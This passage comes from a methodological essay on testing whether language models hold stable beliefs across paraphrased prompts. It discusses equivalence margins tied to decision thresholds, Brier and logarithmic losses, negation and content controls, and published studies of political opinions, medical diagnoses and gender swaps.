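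*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for applying the third step to opinions. The researchers used the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions to agree or disagree with. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B at temperature zero with ten wordings of the request for an opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims about particular uses of a model rather than global claims about its values.

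In that experiment, only the request changed and the proposition stayed the same word for word, so the contradictions cannot come from a paraphrase that accidentally stated a different proposition. They could still come from how a model interprets "thoughts" and "view", though few people would expect that to reverse an opinion.

Both models stayed in the same quadrant of the compass, economically left and socially libertarian, under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a finding that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. A claim that a model leans left can therefore remain true under rewording even though a claim about its view on one proposition does not.

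Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, challenge the third step more directly. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to ask for either a probability or a decision. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, then used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

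On this account, answers can contradict each other and still express one belief. A model might give an event a 60% probability but turn down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which would make money on average at any probability above a third. If one underlying number predicts both responses, the model may have a belief that it translates badly into bets. Smolin and Wilder found such contradictions much less often in the most capable models.

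I think this weakens the third step without refuting it. *(A large shift still shows that at least one of the two answers misstates the belief, if there is one.)*

A researcher who sees such a shift can no longer justify reporting either answer as the model's belief, but needs other evidence to conclude that the model has no belief.

### Margins that follow from the use

Suppose a clinic screens patients for kidney disease on the basis of a model's credence, its degree of belief expressed as a probability. If a missed case costs twice as much as an unnecessary test, testing pays off above a threshold of

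t = (cost of an unnecessary test) / (cost of an unnecessary test + cost of a missed case) = 1/3

A rewording that lowers the model's credence by 3 percentage points changes the decision for a patient at 36%, but even a fall of 50 points doesn't change it for a patient at 90%. The margin is therefore the distance from the model's credence to the decision threshold, which differs from patient to patient. Only shifts towards the threshold matter, so a one-sided test is enough.

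Crossing the threshold always changes the action, but the resulting loss isn't always large. If the right probability is p and the threshold is t, the wrong action adds an expected loss of |p − t| times the sum of the losses from the two possible errors. For the patient at 36%, skipping the test adds an expected loss of 3 × (0.36 − 0.333) = 0.08 times the loss from an unnecessary test. If one of two answers is right and the other is δ away on the other side of the threshold, acting on the wrong answer adds an expected loss of at most δ times the same sum.

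When people use the answers as probabilities without a fixed threshold, the Brier score gives the cost of a shift. If the right probability is p and the model states x, the expected score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the answer, so a model that states p under one wording and p ± δ under another loses δ² on the second. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme based on this score that pays up to one dollar per forecast. Under it, a shift of 5 percentage points costs a quarter of a cent on average, a shift of 10 costs one cent, and a shift of 20 costs four cents.

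The δ² limit applies only if one of the two answers is right. If the right probability is 50% and the model's answer is 70% under one wording and 80% under another, the losses are 0.04 and 0.09. The 10-point shift raises the loss by 0.05, five times δ². A researcher who uses this limit to justify a margin needs some evidence that the model is well calibrated.

In a comparison between two models, each model's margin has to be less than half the gap between their scores, as in the leaderboard example, so a 6-point gap needs a margin below 3 points. *BioPulse-QA* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical questions, reports a 6-point gap on questions about drug labels, where OpenAI's o1 had an F1 score of 0.91 and GPT-4o had 0.85. On paraphrased questions, o1 fell to 0.825 and GPT-4o rose to 0.87.

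A bigger gap in the same benchmark also reversed. On clinical guidelines, Gemini 2.0 Flash trailed Llama-3.1-8B by 19 points on the original questions and led by 3 on the paraphrases. The scores come from a subset of the questions, so sampling noise may explain part of these reversals. The scores measure accuracy, not belief, but the same arithmetic applies to a claim that one model is more confident of something than another.

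### A "yes" rate is not a degree of belief

These margins apply to credences, while most studies of rewording measure how often a model says "yes". A model that says "yes" 80% of the time may not have a credence of 80%. In the model that Smolin and Wilder fitted, the log odds of "yes" are a constant plus b times the log odds of the belief. A large b means the model almost always says "yes" above some threshold and almost always says "no" below it. The strongest models came closer to this pattern than the weaker ones.

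Suppose b is 10 and the threshold is 50%. If rewording lowers the credence from 52% to 48%, the "yes" rate falls from 69% to 31%. A 4-point drop in credence produces a 38-point drop in the "yes" rate, which fails any reasonable equivalence test. But if the credence falls from 90% to 70%, the "yes" rate stays above 99.9% and the test passes, although the belief is much weaker.

A researcher who wants to make a claim about the strength of a belief should ask for a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measure the inferred belief relatively well, especially in highly capable models. Asking for a probability can also require fewer answers. If the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points across answers, a test with a 10-point margin needs about 17 answers per phrasing for 80% power, compared with about 430 for a "yes" rate near 50%.

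### Two shifts that look small

A change that falls within a margin set in percentage points can still matter. In the table, the factor is the number by which the odds are multiplied. The last two columns give the expected loss from using the second probability when the first is right. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

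| Shift | Size | Factor | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.48 | 4 points | 1.2 | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 to 0.94 | 5 points | 6.3 | 0.0025 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 20 points | 2.7 | 0.0400 | 0.092 |

A shift in the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48% is small, but it reverses which answer is more likely. Reporting only the more likely answer would attribute opposite beliefs to the model under the two wordings, when the better conclusion is that it is undecided under both. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a claim that the model favours "yes" is safe only if the probability of "yes" under the reference wording is above 55% by enough to allow for sampling noise.

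At temperature zero, a tiny shift in a model's probabilities can change its answer if those probabilities are nearly even. This also makes the results of Röttger and colleagues harder to interpret, because their count of contradictions doesn't show how many of the 23 propositions involved such small shifts for GPT-3.5 and how many were real reversals.

The shift from 0.99 to 0.94 is more serious than its size suggests, because the probability of being wrong rises from 1% to 6%. Someone who trusts the 99% figure would accept a bet that risks $99 to win $1. If the right probability is 94%, that bet loses $5 on average. Someone who acts only above 95% would also act under one wording but not the other. Claims that a model is nearly certain therefore need a margin expressed in odds, or a threshold that the probability must stay above under every wording.

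### Answers that never change

A model that says "yes" to every question, or refuses every question, gives the same answers when the questions are reworded. With a large enough sample, it will pass the equivalence test at any margin, however narrow, but its answers give no evidence of a belief. The experiment also needs positive controls, which are questions that a model with the belief should answer differently.

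The simplest control is the negated question. If Y is the "yes" rate for a question and N the "yes" rate for its negation, Y + N should be close to 100% for a consistent model. If the model also has a clear view, Y and N should be far apart.

| Model | Y | N | Y + N − 100 | Y − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | +100 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | −100 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
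| Consistent, with a clear view | 82% | 15% | −3 | +67 |

The random model passes a paraphrase test and has the right sum, so a researcher also has to check the difference. An undecided model would produce the same numbers as the random one. To tell the two apart, the study should include questions about well-known facts, on which a competent model ought to have a view.

The sum can have its own equivalence test. With 200 answers to each version, the 90% interval for the last model's sum runs from 9.1 points below 100% to 3.1 points above it, which is within a margin of 10 points.

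Negating a statement often exposes problems that paraphrasing does not. Herrmann and Levinstein recall an earlier test of a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model takes a statement to be true. The probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when they added negated sentences. Röttger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist on a negated version of the Political Compass Test.

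Hase and colleagues found a similar weakness in logical consistency. When a model correctly accepted a claim such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right 85.6% of the time about a second claim that follows from the first, such as "a viper has a brain". But when the model wrongly rejected the second claim, it rejected the first only 16.5% of the time, although rejecting the second logically requires rejecting the first.

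A model may fail a negation test because it handles the word "not" badly, even if it has the belief. It therefore helps to include controls that change the content without a negation, such as a different city or a different test result. The experiment on Ronald Fisher used "eugenicist" and "geneticist" as these controls.

Controls also affect how strongly a pass supports a claim of belief. If a model with a stable belief would pass the paraphrase test 90% of the time, and a model with a fixed stock answer would always pass, then a pass slightly favours the stock answer. If the researcher adds a negation control, and the model with a stable belief passes both tests 80% of the time but the model with a stock answer does so only 5% of the time, passing both multiplies the odds of belief over a stock answer by 16.

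### The study of 919 medical questions

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases as the baseline for testing a different claim, that a model treats male and female patients differently. Researchers often test this claim by changing the patient's gender in a case description and counting how often the diagnosis changes. Yang and colleagues object that this edit also changes the wording, and a model may react to any change in wording.

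The researchers took 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those in which gender mattered clinically. They made one version of each question by swapping all the gendered words, and another by having GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence, with instructions to change about the same share of the text. They tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output). The intervals below are approximations from the published p-values.

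| Model | Changed after gender swap | Changed after paraphrase | Excess | One-sided p | 90% interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 | −1.4 to +3.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.038 | +0.1 to +2.7 |

The abstract gives only the first row and calls the two rates "statistically indistinguishable". That phrase reports a difference test, which doesn't establish that the rates are equivalent. The smaller model's data are consistent with a gender swap changing up to 3 points more answers than a paraphrase does. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points is well within that range, so the two rows do not conflict. Yang and colleagues warn that their null results do not necessarily mean there is no effect.

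The paraphrase column is more troubling for a claim about belief. Rewriting a single sentence changed the smaller model's diagnosis on about one question in seven. Yang and colleagues report repeat runs only for another dataset, so some of these diagnoses might have changed without any edit. They also acknowledge that any rewording of a case description might change its meaning, since a small change can affect how reliable the patient seems.

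The share of changed answers also depends on how much of the text is reworded. In a separate experiment with 100 cases, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether patients could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the text to 14% when they changed 60%. A claim of robustness should therefore include the extent of the rewording.

As a positive control, they swapped the gendered words in 100 cases and asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The swap changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Paraphrasing changed it in 3% of cases for the smaller model and none for the larger. The Llama models clearly detected the patient's gender. But different models answered the 919 diagnostic questions, so this control does not show whether those models detected the swap.

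Counting changed answers can still miss a real effect. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 biographies belonged to professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. But gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was nearly certain about most biographies. If the model had given a biography a 50% probability of "professor", the same effect would lower it to 38%.

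### People as a benchmark

People's answers also depend on wording, and people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day. Smolin and Wilder point out that the contradictions critics find in models also occur in humans. If the purpose is to ask whether models have beliefs in the sense that people do, it would be odd to set a margin so narrow that most people would fail the test.

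A human benchmark has to use the same questions as the model test. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) comes close to the right design, with 7,200 human readings and 28,800 model readings of case descriptions, some with altered gender or style. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that these changes affected the models more than the human experts. When they repeated the model tests with paraphrases as a baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. The human readings would need the same baseline.

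Ideally, such a study would also show some people the unchanged question twice. Suppose 12% of clinicians change their answer on a second reading of the same case, and 15% change it when the case is reworded. Rewording accounts for only 3 percentage points, which a researcher could use as the margin for how much rewording adds to a model's rate of changed answers. Passing the test would show that the model is about as steady as clinicians on these cases. It would not show that either has a firm belief, because people also give unstable answers to questions they have never thought about.

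### When the wording changes more than the words

One objection to the whole approach is that a shift in answers may have nothing to do with belief, because the paraphrase may have changed the question's meaning. In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (2025), people checked paraphrases that a model had misclassified and found that between about 13% and 36%, depending on the group, had lost the original meaning or added information.

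The answer format can also shift a model's answers. Without an instruction to choose an option, one version of GPT-3.5 gave Röttger and colleagues a usable answer to only one of the 62 propositions. With such an instruction, the GPT-3.5 models answered at least 80% of them. A shift between these two formats is weak evidence of what the model thinks of the propositions.

Sometimes a rewording changes a model's answers because it leads the model to misunderstand a task it can do. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models to confirm what a user had claimed to believe, whether or not it was true. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower for true claims. Many of the models were checking the facts instead of reporting the user's belief, and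 telling them not to do so narrowed the gap.

These cases are a reason to test changes to the proposition, the request and the answer format separately, and to have people check the paraphrases. They also mean that a failed equivalence test only removes one piece of support for a belief claim. The researcher still has to find out which part of the prompt caused the shift in answers.

### When the stability comes from training

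The opposite objection is that a model's answers can be stable because its developers trained it to give a stock reply. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 responses in which models had not chosen an option, and 95 of them stressed that the model could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no usable answers however forcefully they were prompted to choose. A researcher who recorded these replies as "no opinion" would find them very robust to paraphrase.

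In the most relevant recent study of opinions, *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had validated. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" under deterministic settings. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Because people had validated the paraphrases, changes in meaning are a less likely explanation for the differences.

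A model that answered "Neither" to all 200 questions would rank first for stability. A stability ranking is therefore evidence about beliefs only for models that also give different answers to questions that should have different answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly consistent with itself but differed from the other models more often, so consistency across wordings does not imply agreement with other models about the content.

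Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute robustness more to alignment training and reasoning design than to model size. That may be true, but five models that differ in many other ways are too few to separate these causes. If it is true, the stock-reply objection becomes stronger, because models also learn to decline to give opinions during alignment training.

Hase and colleagues showed that training can make a model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. They corrected a model's wrong answers one question at a time by adjusting its parameters. For questions about players' teams and similar facts, agreement across paraphrases rose from 61% to 95%. They describe the result as a fairly consistent belief, but a sceptic could call it a trained response that happens to cover the paraphrases.

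We can decide between these descriptions by looking beyond paraphrases. A belief should affect the model's inferences, bets and decisions, whereas a stock reply has few connections to anything else the model does. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence insufficient without their other criteria. Many properties of a statement besides its truth stay the same when it is reworded, such as whether most Westerners believe it.

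*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model would keep a belief if it assumed, in turn, each of the other statements that it does not reject. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for what medicines treat. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them, even compared with beliefs that the model held with similar probability.

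### Reporting the claim

A report of a belief should name the proposition, the margin and its reason, the paraphrases, the controls and the use for which the claim is good enough. For the kidney example, with invented results, it might read:

"For this patient, the model's stated probability of kidney disease averaged 46%. We tested 62 randomly drawn paraphrases that two readers had accepted, and for each one the 90% interval for the shift lay within ±10 percentage points. We fixed that margin in advance because our screening threshold of 33% is 13 points away. The model gave the negated statement 52%, and its probability of disease fell to 9% when we replaced the abnormal test results with normal ones. We therefore treat 46% as the model's working estimate for this screening decision."
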